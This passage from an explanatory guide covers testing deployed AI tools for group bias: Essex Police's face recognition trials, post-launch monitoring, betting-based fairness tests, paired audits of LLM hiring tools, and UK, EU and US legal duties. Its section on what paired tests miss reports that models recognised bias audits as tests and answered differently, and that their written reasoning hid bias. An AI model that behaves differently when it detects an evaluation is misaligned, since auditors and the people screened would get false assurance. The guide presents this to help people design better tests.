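Suppose the hospital has 280 sepsis patients in each group, and the tool missed 56 of those who speak the local language (20%) and 73 of those who need an interpreter (26%). The gap is 6 points, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 11.9. The top of the interval is above the 10-point limit, so under the rule the hospital keeps testing. A significance test at the usual 5% level would find no significant difference, and the vendor could truthfully say so. The hospital has to write the limit down before testing, because a manager who was keen to start using the tool might otherwise see the result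 and decide that 12 points was acceptable.

### Silent trials, replays and recruited people

The hospital's test is a silent trial, in which a system runs on live cases and nobody acts on its output. A deployer can also run the system on past local cases or on people recruited for the test.

| | Silent trial | Replay of past cases | Field test with recruited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the test | The people the deployer serves now | The people it served earlier | Volunteers or actors |
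| Right answers | Need separate checks | Often on file, but perhaps only for cases someone chose to check | Known in advance |
| Main advantage | Current people, data and equipment | Speed, and a fair comparison of versions and thresholds | Shows whom the system misses |
| Main weakness | Slow for small groups and rare outcomes | Conditions may have changed | Recruits may not look or behave like the real population |

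A replay has to give the system only the data that would have been available at the time. If the hospital replays records that staff completed after discharge, the tool may "predict" sepsis from an antibiotic that a doctor prescribed because of the sepsis. A silent trial avoids this problem.

In live face recognition, a silent trial can reveal false alerts but not misses, because nobody knows which people on the watchlist walked past. If testers recruit people for the test, they know exactly who passed the camera and when, so they can count misses. Police have also run "operational" trials on real suspects, but officers who stop people because of an alert are already using the system. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* describes ten such trials in London between 2016 and 2019, and the researchers questioned whether they were really trials.

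### The US tests in Essex's purchase file

Essex Police, a force east of London, began using live face recognition in August 2024, with an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight. According to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's evidence on bias at the time of purchase consisted of summaries, provided by the vendor, of two US tests from 2022.

A NIST test measured the algorithm's false match rate, which is how often it wrongly judged that two images showed the same person. According to the summary, NIST set the threshold so that this rate was 0.0010 for white men. At that threshold, the rate was 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. The summary presents the difference between the highest and lowest rates, 0.0006, as the smallest "bias differential" of any algorithm tested. The highest rate was 2.2 times the lowest.

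NIST confirmed to Computer Weekly that the measure concerns one-to-one comparisons (*Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*), such as an airport gate checking a traveller against one passport. A police camera in Essex compares each passing face with about 2,000 images. If every comparison had the error rates in the summary, and the errors were independent, the system would wrongly alert on about 89% of Black women and 63% of white women who walked past.

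No police force could work with a false match rate as high as the one in the US figures, so it has to use a much stricter threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's results at Essex's setting of 55 imply roughly one false match in 100 million comparisons, about 100,000 times rarer than in the US figures. A small gap between groups at the lenient setting does not imply a small gap at the strict one, as the laboratory's results for Black women at a threshold of 45 showed. The NIST scientist Patrick Grother told Computer Weekly that some developers do not build their search as a series of single comparisons, so multiplying the one-to-one rate by the length of the list may also be wrong.

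The algorithm NIST tested was also out of date. Corsight had last submitted one in mid-2022, but the laboratory later tested a version called Apollo 4. Computer Weekly found nothing on NIST's website to support the figure of 0.0006. It did find a comparison across ages, sexes and ethnicities in which the group with the most false matches had 113 times as many as the group with the fewest. At least 21 algorithms did better on this measure, and the best, from Idemia, had a ratio of 5.

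In the second test, the US Department of Homeland Security reported that Corsight's algorithm identified 99.8% of people overall and more than 99.3% in every skin tone group. This is good evidence about correct matches in that setting, but the test did not compare false matches between groups. When Corsight later advertised itself as "#1", the department said it did not know what the claim referred to.

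Kent Police, Essex's neighbour, uses much of the same evidence. Its equality assessment lists both US tests, the Cambridge study discussed below, and a review of a false alert on 19 October 2024, the date of Essex's first false alert (Kent Police, 2026).

### What Essex tested itself

On 23 and 24 July 2024, shortly before the first deployment, Essex Police ran an acceptance test with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It covered accuracy and practical matters such as installation, alerts, weather and performance under load. The test produced no false positives at a threshold of 45, and the force chose 55 to be safer. Its assessment doesn't give the number of officers or any results by group. If 30 officers had taken part, a result of no false alerts would still have been compatible with a false alert rate of up to 10%.

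The force evidently did not regard this as much of a bias test either. It told Big Brother Watch, in reply to a request, that by 16 January 2025 it had neither done nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. In an earlier version of its equality assessment, the force promised a threshold of at least 60, based on the laboratory's test of software from another company, NEC. Essex used Corsight's software at a threshold of 55 in every deployment.

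On 19 October 2024, the force's cameras in Southend scanned 39,401 faces and produced five alerts, one of them false. Staff then reran the footage with the same watchlist of 1,322 people and a threshold of 40, and got alerts for nine people, including the original five. The extra four looked like the people on the watchlist, although staff could not be certain, so the live system had probably missed them. Four people are too few to compare groups, but a deployer can learn something about misses with little effort by rerunning its own footage.

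### Half in Chelmsford, 89% in London and Cardiff

The first proper field test took place in February 2025, six months after the system went live. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, Essex, during a real deployment. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It correctly identified men more often than women, and Black participants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones.

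The researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants. If each actor had walked only once, a 10-point gap would have a standard error of at least 8 points, so the finding probably rests on repeated walks. If so, its strength depends on how the analysis accounted for the similarity between walks by the same person.

This gap affects people who are on the watchlist. If 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walked past a camera, the police would find about ten more of the Black people. A force that catches Black suspects more often than equally wanted white ones is not enforcing the law equally, even if nobody has a right to escape the police. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that this "warrants further investigation" (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

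False alerts were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. The Cambridge report describes this as unlikely to be chance alone. If errors had been spread evenly, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time. Essex's assessment, however, summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications. Both statements could be true if most of these errors occurred at thresholds below 55. Six people is also a very small sample.

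The National Physical Laboratory's test gave a much better result, with 89% correctly identified at the same threshold and no significant gap between groups. There are several possible reasons:

- **Light and season.** The laboratory's footage came from bright, sunny days in July and August, while the Cambridge test took place in February. Even among those summer days, the identification rate varied from 84% to 93%.
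- **Watchlist photographs.** The laboratory used photographs of its participants in even light, taken on the same day as their walks.
- **Behaviour.** It also asked participants not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.
- **Equipment and software.** It replayed stored footage from cameras in London and Cardiff, whereas Cambridge tested Essex's vans in use. The software version may have differed too.

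Nobody has established how much each of these mattered. The 38-point difference is far larger than the laboratory's day-to-day variation, so weather is unlikely to explain all of it.

The two studies' findings on bias are closer than their conclusions suggest. The laboratory's system identified 90.8% of Black and 87.6% of white participants, so the odds of being identified (the chance of a match divided by the chance of a miss) were 1.4 times as high for Black participants. A 10-point gap around Cambridge's average of 50.7% gives a ratio of about 1.5. A similar difference in odds could therefore produce a small percentage-point gap when the system identifies nearly everyone and a large one when conditions are hard. If so, the Chelmsford figure is more relevant to Essex, at least in winter.

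Essex Police took the conflicting results to an independent ethics committee in November 2025. The committee advised the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing both research teams together to explain the difference, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). It also recommended regular testing suited to the community in Essex. The force told the committee that copying other forces' trials might not be suitable because populations differ between counties. That is a good reason to give weight to the Chelmsford test, yet the force's claim that a threshold of 55 is equitable relies heavily on footage from London and Cardiff.

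The force also consulted Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, who advised against setting the threshold above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, or below 50 without exceptional need. A threshold of 51 would identify another 1.7% of people on the watchlist, but Taylor doubted that this was worth raising the false alarm rate by 0.23 percentage points. That increase comes from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 images. With Essex's usual 2,000, it would be about one extra false alert for every 39,000 faces, which makes the choice much closer. Essex kept the threshold at 55, although the Cambridge researchers had advised that the force could safely lower it.

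### Why the deployments stopped

Before the pause, Essex Police last used the system on 26 August 2025. The force's own documents give different reasons for the pause. Jennings attributes it to three false alerts in nine days, but later in the same assessment lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge study. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* mentions only the study. Biometric Update later reported that the force had paused for an audit by the ICO, the data protection regulator, but the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) states that the pause came before the audit.

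Both of the force's reasons may be true, but they call for different remedies, because the Cambridge gap concerned the algorithm and the false alerts mostly pointed to poor photographs. After the Southend error, which involved a thumbnail image, Corsight changed the software to reject such images. Ten months later the software accepted an image of only 1.9 kilobytes, and a false alert followed on 18 August. Someone could have found this fault in minutes by trying to upload a poor photograph.

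The false alert on 26 August is more worrying. The system gave a score of 75 to a false match from a side-on photograph of a missing child, while no false alert in the laboratory's test had scored above 61. A threshold that looked safe with front-facing custody photographs therefore failed with a picture that a family might well supply.

Corsight has since raised the minimum face size for both watchlist photographs and camera images. That should help with small, blurred images, but it would not necessarily exclude a large image of a face seen from the side.

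The ICO audited Essex Police in November 2025, with the force's consent, and published the results in March 2026. It found "reasonable" assurance that the force's live face recognition complied with data protection law. It also told the force to reduce the accuracy and bias risks before deploying the system again, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The audit examined how the force handles data and manages risks, so a good rating does not show that the algorithm treats groups equally.

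The ICO also said that all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias that comes from who is on the watchlist. Essex Police does not normally collect data on the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot tell how closely they resemble the laboratory's evenly balanced list. The ICO later made 107 recommendations to the five forces it had audited, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer.

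### Back in use with a changed algorithm

Essex Police resumed deployments of live facial recognition in April 2026. Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026) reports that the force made 38 arrests with the system in May, bringing the total since 2024 to 162. These figures suggest that the system is useful to the police, but they do not show which people it fails to identify.

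Corsight says it has changed the algorithm to reduce the gap in correct identifications and is working on further improvements. The force believes the update has corrected the problem, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. The force's February 2026 assessment contains no independent test of the changed algorithm and does not state which version the vans now run. No such test appears to have been published since. The threshold is still 55, but a score of 55 from the changed algorithm may not be equivalent to a 55 from the old one.

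The force argues that Britain had no agreed standard or compulsory test when it bought the system, so it had to rely on what the vendor could provide. It then commissioned two independent studies, published both, stopped deployments and took outside advice. It counted four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces before the pause, and found no disparity between groups in what happened after an alert. Few deployers have done or published as much. But records of what happened after an alert leave out everyone the system failed to recognise, and those misses produced the gap Cambridge found.

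The force also overstates its case when it says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The laboratory found significant differences in false alerts at thresholds of 50 and below, and Cambridge had a separate concern about the six misidentified people.

Big Brother Watch (2026) accused Essex of having "taken this facial recognition company's claims at face value" and deployed a system it had not tested. The second charge is not literally true, because the system went through an acceptance test in July 2024. But that test could not have revealed a moderate gap between groups, and the cameras were used on the public for six months before anyone ran a test that could. The campaigners are therefore right that Essex deployed the system before it had been adequately tested for bias.

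The quickest way to check Corsight's changes would be to replay the laboratory's footage through the current version, since that footage has already been used to test two vendors' software. But Essex would have to repeat the field test with its own vans to find out whether the system still identifies only half of the people on the watchlist in Chelmsford, and whether the 10-point gap has closed.

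## Monitoring after launch and after updates

A local test measures how one version of a system performs on the people included in the test. Essex Police's vendor changed its algorithm after the field test in Chelmsford, so the error rates measured there may no longer apply. A deployer can detect such changes from its own records, but it has to plan those records before launch. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later if nobody collected it from the start.

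### What to log

To calculate error rates by group later, an evaluator needs a record of every case, including those the tool did not flag.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Inputs, exactly as the tool received them | Rerunning the case on a new version |
| Score and threshold | Calculating error rates at other thresholds |
| Version of the model and its settings | Separating results before and after an update |
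| Staff decision, and whether staff saw the score | Comparing error rates before and after human review |
| Outcome, its date and who established it | Judging whether the tool was right |
| Why someone checked the case (a flag, a random check or a complaint) | Giving each case the right weight |
| Group, and whether the person stated it or someone inferred it | Comparing groups |

Many case systems overwrite data when staff correct a record, so the log needs its own copy of the inputs. The deployer can record each person's group in a separate, restricted file. The deployer still needs the random checks of unflagged cases described earlier.

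### Outcomes that arrive late or change

A lender may wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower defaults, and the first outcomes to arrive may not be typical. If investigators clear most wrongly flagged applicants within a month, but take four months when an applicant needs a translator, a count of wrong flags after two months will miss most of those involving applicants who needed a translator. Comparing cases of the same age, such as all January cases six months later, and reporting how many are still open in each group is safer. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends watching for shifts in scores and inputs while outcomes are pending, including shifts within groups.

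A tool can also change the outcome it predicts. In the sepsis example, early treatment would make correct warnings look like false alarms. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that staff can arrange follow-up appointments for those at high risk.

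Staff responses to a tool's flags can create a false gap in its measured precision between groups. Suppose 40% of flagged patients in each group would return without a follow-up appointment, and an appointment halves that risk. If 90% of flagged patients in group A get one, 22% return. If only 50% in group B do, 30% return. The tool appears less precise for group A only because more patients in that group got appointments.

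The hospital could withhold the appointment from a random fifth of flagged patients and measure precision on them alone, which would give about 40% in both groups. But this denies help to people at high risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback effects, notes that these comparison groups are hard to set up for readmission and mortality models.

Alternatively, the hospital can use the flagged patients who got no appointment, weighting each by one divided by the chance that a similar patient gets none. This fails if staff act on every flag, because that leaves no such patients. It also assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the staff's choice and the outcome. Ignoring the problem is worse. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a monitor that ignored feedback ranged from the fastest to one of the slowest at detecting a decline in the model.

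### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

If a deployer tests for a gap every week at the usual 5% significance level, using only that week's cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if there is no gap.

Testing all the data collected so far produces fewer false alarms, because successive tests share most of their data, but the chance of at least one false alarm still grows with each test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated runs of 100 tests on a growing dataset with no true difference, and 37.6% of the runs gave a significant result at least once. With unlimited data, the figure can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

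### A test that allows continuous checking

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that a deployer can check after every case. A hypothetical sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the tool treats two groups differently. If the stake grows large enough, that is evidence that the treatment differs.

To compare false positive rates, the deployer takes one person from each group whom the tool should not have flagged. A and B equal 1 if the tool wrongly flagged that group's person and 0 if it did not. After each pair,

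new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (B − A)],

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the pair's results are known. With λ = 0.2, the sceptic is betting that the tool wrongly flags group B more often.

| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiply by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not flagged | Not flagged | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Not flagged | Flagged | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Flagged | Not flagged | 0.8 | 0.96 |
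| 4 | Not flagged | Flagged | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Flagged | Flagged | 1 | 1.15 |
| 6 | Not flagged | Flagged | 1.2 | 1.38 |

The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. This threshold limits false alarms because the bet is fair when the two rates are equal, so the average stake stays at 1. If 1,000 sceptics made such bets and stopped on reaching 20, their stakes would total about 1,000 on average, so no more than about 50 of them could hold 20. This limit holds however often the deployer looks. In the simulation with 100 looks, tests of this type gave false alarms in about 2% of runs.

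Chugg and colleagues adjust λ after each pair so the bet follows whichever group has been doing worse. Their test can also allow for a tolerated gap by subtracting it from each pair's difference. A stake that stays near 1, like a non-significant result, does not show that the tool is fair.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a related test that can also end in a verdict of compliance. When the true gap was close to the tolerated one, the test often ran out of data before reaching a verdict. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of the gap and its margin of error after every observation, which gives a deployer more information than an alarm does.

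### How long it takes to detect a 5-point gap

The smaller group limits the number of pairs. The table shows roughly how long an alarm takes on average if the sceptic knows the best bet from the start. The author calculated these figures for a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| True error rates | Pairs needed | At 20 pairs a month | At 100 a month | At 500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 520 | 26 months | 5 months | 1 month |
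| 20% and 25% | 840 | 42 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10% and 25% | 76 | 4 months | under 1 month | under 1 month |

In practice the test has to estimate the best bet from the data, so detecting the 5-point gaps could take about 1.5 to 2.5 times as many pairs.

The hospital in the earlier sepsis example has 400 patients a month who need an interpreter, of whom 20 develop sepsis. It would need at least three and a half years to detect a gap between miss rates of 20% and 25%. With 380 patients a month who don't develop sepsis, it could detect a gap between false alarm rates of 10% and 15% in about two to four months. Monitoring can catch large gaps quickly, but to detect small gaps in rare outcomes, a small deployer would have to pool data with others.

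### Changes that call for a new test

A deployer that knows something has changed should not wait for the alarm.

| Change | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor retrains the model | Run the same logged cases through both versions |
| Threshold | The city flags fewer applications | Recalculate error rates from logged scores |
| Data source | A new application form or camera | Run the tool silently on new cases, since old ones cannot show the effect |
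| People or staff | The tool moves to another district | Repeat the local test there |
| Purpose | A tool for ranking applicants starts to reject them | Reconsider the ground truth and the acceptable gap, then test again |

Each new version also needs a fresh stake, so that results from the old version do not affect the new test. Every restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so a deployer that expects ten updates a year could raise the alarm level from 20 to 200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm that year at 5% or less.

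The contract has to allow retests. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations.

### Tools built on general-purpose language models

Many newer tools for screening résumés or advising patients use another company's general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Claude. The deployer or vendor adds written instructions and connects the model to data such as job descriptions or medical guidelines. Changing the model, the instructions or the data can change the results, so a bias test has to cover the whole configuration.

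In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models showed little bias in simple hiring tests when instructed not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached up to 12% despite similar instructions, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, and a vendor's test without these details would probably have missed it too.

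A deployer can test a configuration with paired inputs. It copies past applications, changing only a signal of group membership, such as the name, and runs each copy separately. It then counts the pairs in which the decision differs. The deployer doesn't need to know the right decision, because the two candidates in each pair are equally qualified. It can save the pairs and rerun them after every update, although *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that researchers usually build such audits by hand and run them once.

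### Results from hiring and health care

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles with distinctively Black or white names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different decisions, gives

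(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 186,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. About 1,000 pairs would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like this, so a deployer can afford the test.

The direction of the gap changed with the model. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap. An employer that changed models could therefore reverse the bias or remove it.

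*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five more recent models and found even less bias. It used 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as belonging to any group did. The test used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so it may have missed biases that appear in other cases.

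Results also depend on the task. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women when deciding whom to call. By contrast, when five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), their estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic".

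In health care, a test that uses only clear cases can miss bias that appears in ambiguous ones. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten model configurations 1,152 invented case descriptions. When the symptoms clearly indicated anorexia, the models diagnosed it almost every time, whatever the patient's group. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the odds of a diagnosis of major depression were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for white patients with the same symptoms. If 30% of white patients received that diagnosis, about 72% of Black patients would.

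### What paired tests miss

A name is a weak signal of a person's demographic group, and it also suggests other things, such as income and education. Real résumés contain other clues to group, and *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could recover ethnic background from résumés without names. This does not prove that models use that information, but Karvonen and Marks found bias when a college affiliation was the only clue. Deployers should therefore vary these other clues as well as names when they test for bias.

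Models may also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models identical applications side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a bias test in 89% of cases. Submitting each copy separately, mixed in with ordinary work, makes the test less obvious.

Decisions can be unstable even when the average gap is near zero. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly one million résumé summaries and found that names affected evaluative language mostly in extreme cases, and that an ordinary audit could miss the resulting harm, which went in both directions. In the data from Gao and colleagues, one Llama model had a gap of 3 points, but its decision changed in 15% of pairs. A deployer should report changes in both directions and run some inputs twice without altering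 them, to see how often the answer changes by chance.

Even a perfect paired test cannot replace measuring error rates on real cases. If a tool rejects good candidates who have taken a career break, it will reject both copies of a résumé that includes one, and the test will show no bias. Yet the tool will harm women more than men if women take more career breaks.

### Records kept for compliance

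Deployers may already keep logs, incident reports and records of staff reviews to satisfy a regulator. Lin and colleagues argue that people often mistake such records for measurements of performance. In their example, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how often the automated driving was disengaged, but a company that tested on easy roads could report fewer disengagements without having a safer car. US crash reports have a similar problem because they do not include how far the cars drove.

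Comparing raw complaint counts can hide bias. Suppose a city receives 20 complaints about wrong flags from group A and 5 from group B. If the tool assessed 10,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, the complaint rate is 0.2% for group A and 0.5% for group B. These rates still measure complaints rather than errors, and people who never learn that the tool flagged them cannot complain. Similarly, nobody can turn Essex Police's count of four false alerts among 2.6 million faces into rates by group without knowing how many people from each group walked past.

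Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and then deciding what data would support it. A record that staff reviewed every flag can support a claim that they followed the procedure. To claim that the review corrected errors equally well for each group, the deployer also needs to know which flags were wrong and how often staff rejected them.

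## Who can demand the evidence

The vendor holds the test reports and the details of the training data, and the deployer can keep its own logs. The person a tool flags usually has none of this evidence. Whether one of them can make another hand over evidence depends on the country, the contract and whether the deployer is a public body.

### The South Wales Police case

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) is probably the clearest British ruling on what a public body has to find out about software it uses. South Wales Police began using live face recognition in 2017, with NEC's NeoFace Watch software. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff who had twice been near the cameras, took the force to court. He lost in 2019 but won on appeal.

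One of his arguments relied on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. When public authorities make decisions, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality of opportunity. The duty applies to the decision-making process rather than the outcome, so Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, only that the force had not properly investigated whether it was.

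The lower court had sided with the force because nothing suggested that this software was biased. The appeal judges said this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking information about possible bias.

The force pointed out that officers checked every match before stopping anyone. The judges replied that people misidentify faces too, and that these checks had nothing to do with whether the force had made enquiries about the software.

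A police officer, Dominic Edgell, had also reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias by sex or ethnicity. Of the alerts, 124 of 188 on men and 84 of 102 on women were false, so precision was 34% for men and 18% for women. This gap does not prove bias, because there may have been fewer wanted women to find, and many of the false alerts on women involved the same two faces.

The judges' more basic objection was that Edgell did not know how many men and women had walked past, because the system deleted the data of everyone it did not match. If women made up 30% of the crowd, a woman was about 1.6 times as likely as a man to set off a false alert. If they made up half, she was about a third less likely. The deletion protects people's privacy, but it also meant the force could not learn the true figure from its deployments. The judges accepted this but held that the software might still have a built-in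 bias, which needed testing. South Wales Police later took part in tests with recruited people, which avoid this problem.

### What the vendor would not disclose

Paul Roberts, a manager at an NEC subsidiary, said in evidence that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that their exact make-up, scale and sources were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence Bridges relied on, replied that this information was not enough to establish whether the algorithm was biased.

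The judges did not decide which of them was right. They noted that the force had obtained Roberts' statement only in response to the lawsuit. The statement dates from November 2018, about a year and a half after the first deployment. The judges wrote that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", but that it did not enable the force to carry out a duty that it could not delegate. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias. The judges did not find that the software was biased, and the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was no clear evidence of bias.

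Before using a system, even in a trial, a public body must therefore take reasonable steps to find out for itself how the system may affect people of different races and sexes. The duty "does not require the impossible", and the reference to independent verification means that trade secrets need not prevent a check, because a laboratory can measure error rates without seeing the training data. Examining the training data, which Jain thought someone had to do, seems neither necessary nor sufficient. A good test can reveal unequal error rates whatever the data contain, and balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates.

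The ruling has limited power. Someone has to bring a case to enforce the duty, and the only remedy Bridges received was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The duty does not bind vendors such as NEC, so a police force cannot use it to make them hand over documents, though it can refuse to buy. By the ruling's standard, the evidence on bias that Essex Police had when it bought Corsight's system looks weak.

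### Vendors' and deployers' duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on private companies as well as public bodies. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The vendor has most of the duties about the system itself. The deployer's column below follows the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a European Commission page that reproduces the legal text.

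| | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examine training, validation and test data for harmful or discriminatory bias, and take steps to prevent and reduce it | Make sure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Documents | Write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for deployers | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months |
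| Use | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Follow the instructions and assign competent, trained staff to oversee the system |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale | Monitor as the instructions describe, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may present a risk |
| People affected | No direct duty to notify them | Tell people that the system helps make decisions about them |

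What a deployer must monitor depends heavily on the vendor's instructions. Article 26 does not explicitly require anyone to compare error rates between groups after launch. A deployer instructed only to count breakdowns and complaints could probably comply without looking for a gap. Six months of logs is also too little for many comparisons, because outcomes can arrive late and small gaps can take years to detect. Deployers should keep logs for longer where data protection law allows.

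Some deployers must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool is exempt. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected and what harm they may suffer. That is hard to do well without error rates by group, which the article does not require.

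An adviser to deployers, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists "That is the vendor's job" among common misconceptions. The vendor does have to do most of the testing, but it cannot know whether a particular city's applicants resemble the people in its test.

### Who may inspect the files

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can demand the vendor's technical documentation and, under certain conditions, its datasets and source code. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, the Office's inspectors can enter premises, copy records and order a company to give them access to its system. A company that obstructs them risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily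 turnover.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get the same documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the vendor or deployer if necessary. If the documents don't show whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

Deployers, journalists, researchers and the people a system flags have no comparable right to the technical documentation. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but that explanation doesn't include other applicants' results, which are needed to calculate an error rate.

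### The new dates, and the systems they leave out

The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the amended Article 113, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The amendments postponed only part of the Act, and a deployer can already rely on Article 4a to process sensitive data for bias testing.

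A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool in 2026 could still sell the unchanged tool to new employers in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

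This discourages vendors from fixing old tools, because redesigning one to reduce a gap between groups may bring it under the Act when leaving it unchanged would not. Private buyers of an older product should therefore ask when it first went on sale and whether the vendor considers it covered.

The EU's stated reason for the delay was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, a vendor that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Act does not set a maximum acceptable gap or a minimum number of people to test, so without an agreed standard two vendors can do very different amounts of testing and both believe they comply.

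### Federal and state rules in the United States

US federal law gives deployers no general right to see a vendor's bias tests. The main pressure to test comes from discrimination law, especially the disparate impact rule. Under this rule, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing that rule. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and later that year the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about employers, moved to close its pending ones. Job applicants can still sue, because the order did not repeal the Civil Rights Act. The Federal Trade Commission's case against IntelliVision shows another route, since false advertising is unlawful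 whether or not the product discriminates.

Federal purchasing rules give agencies some leverage of their own. Two memos from the White House budget office, M-25-21 and M-25-22, issued in April 2025, direct agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it, and to write contracts that allow this. A later memo on "unbiased AI" requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but meeting that requirement is not evidence about error rates by group.

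Several states have their own rules for hiring:

- California's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well, and what it did about the results.
- Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use it.
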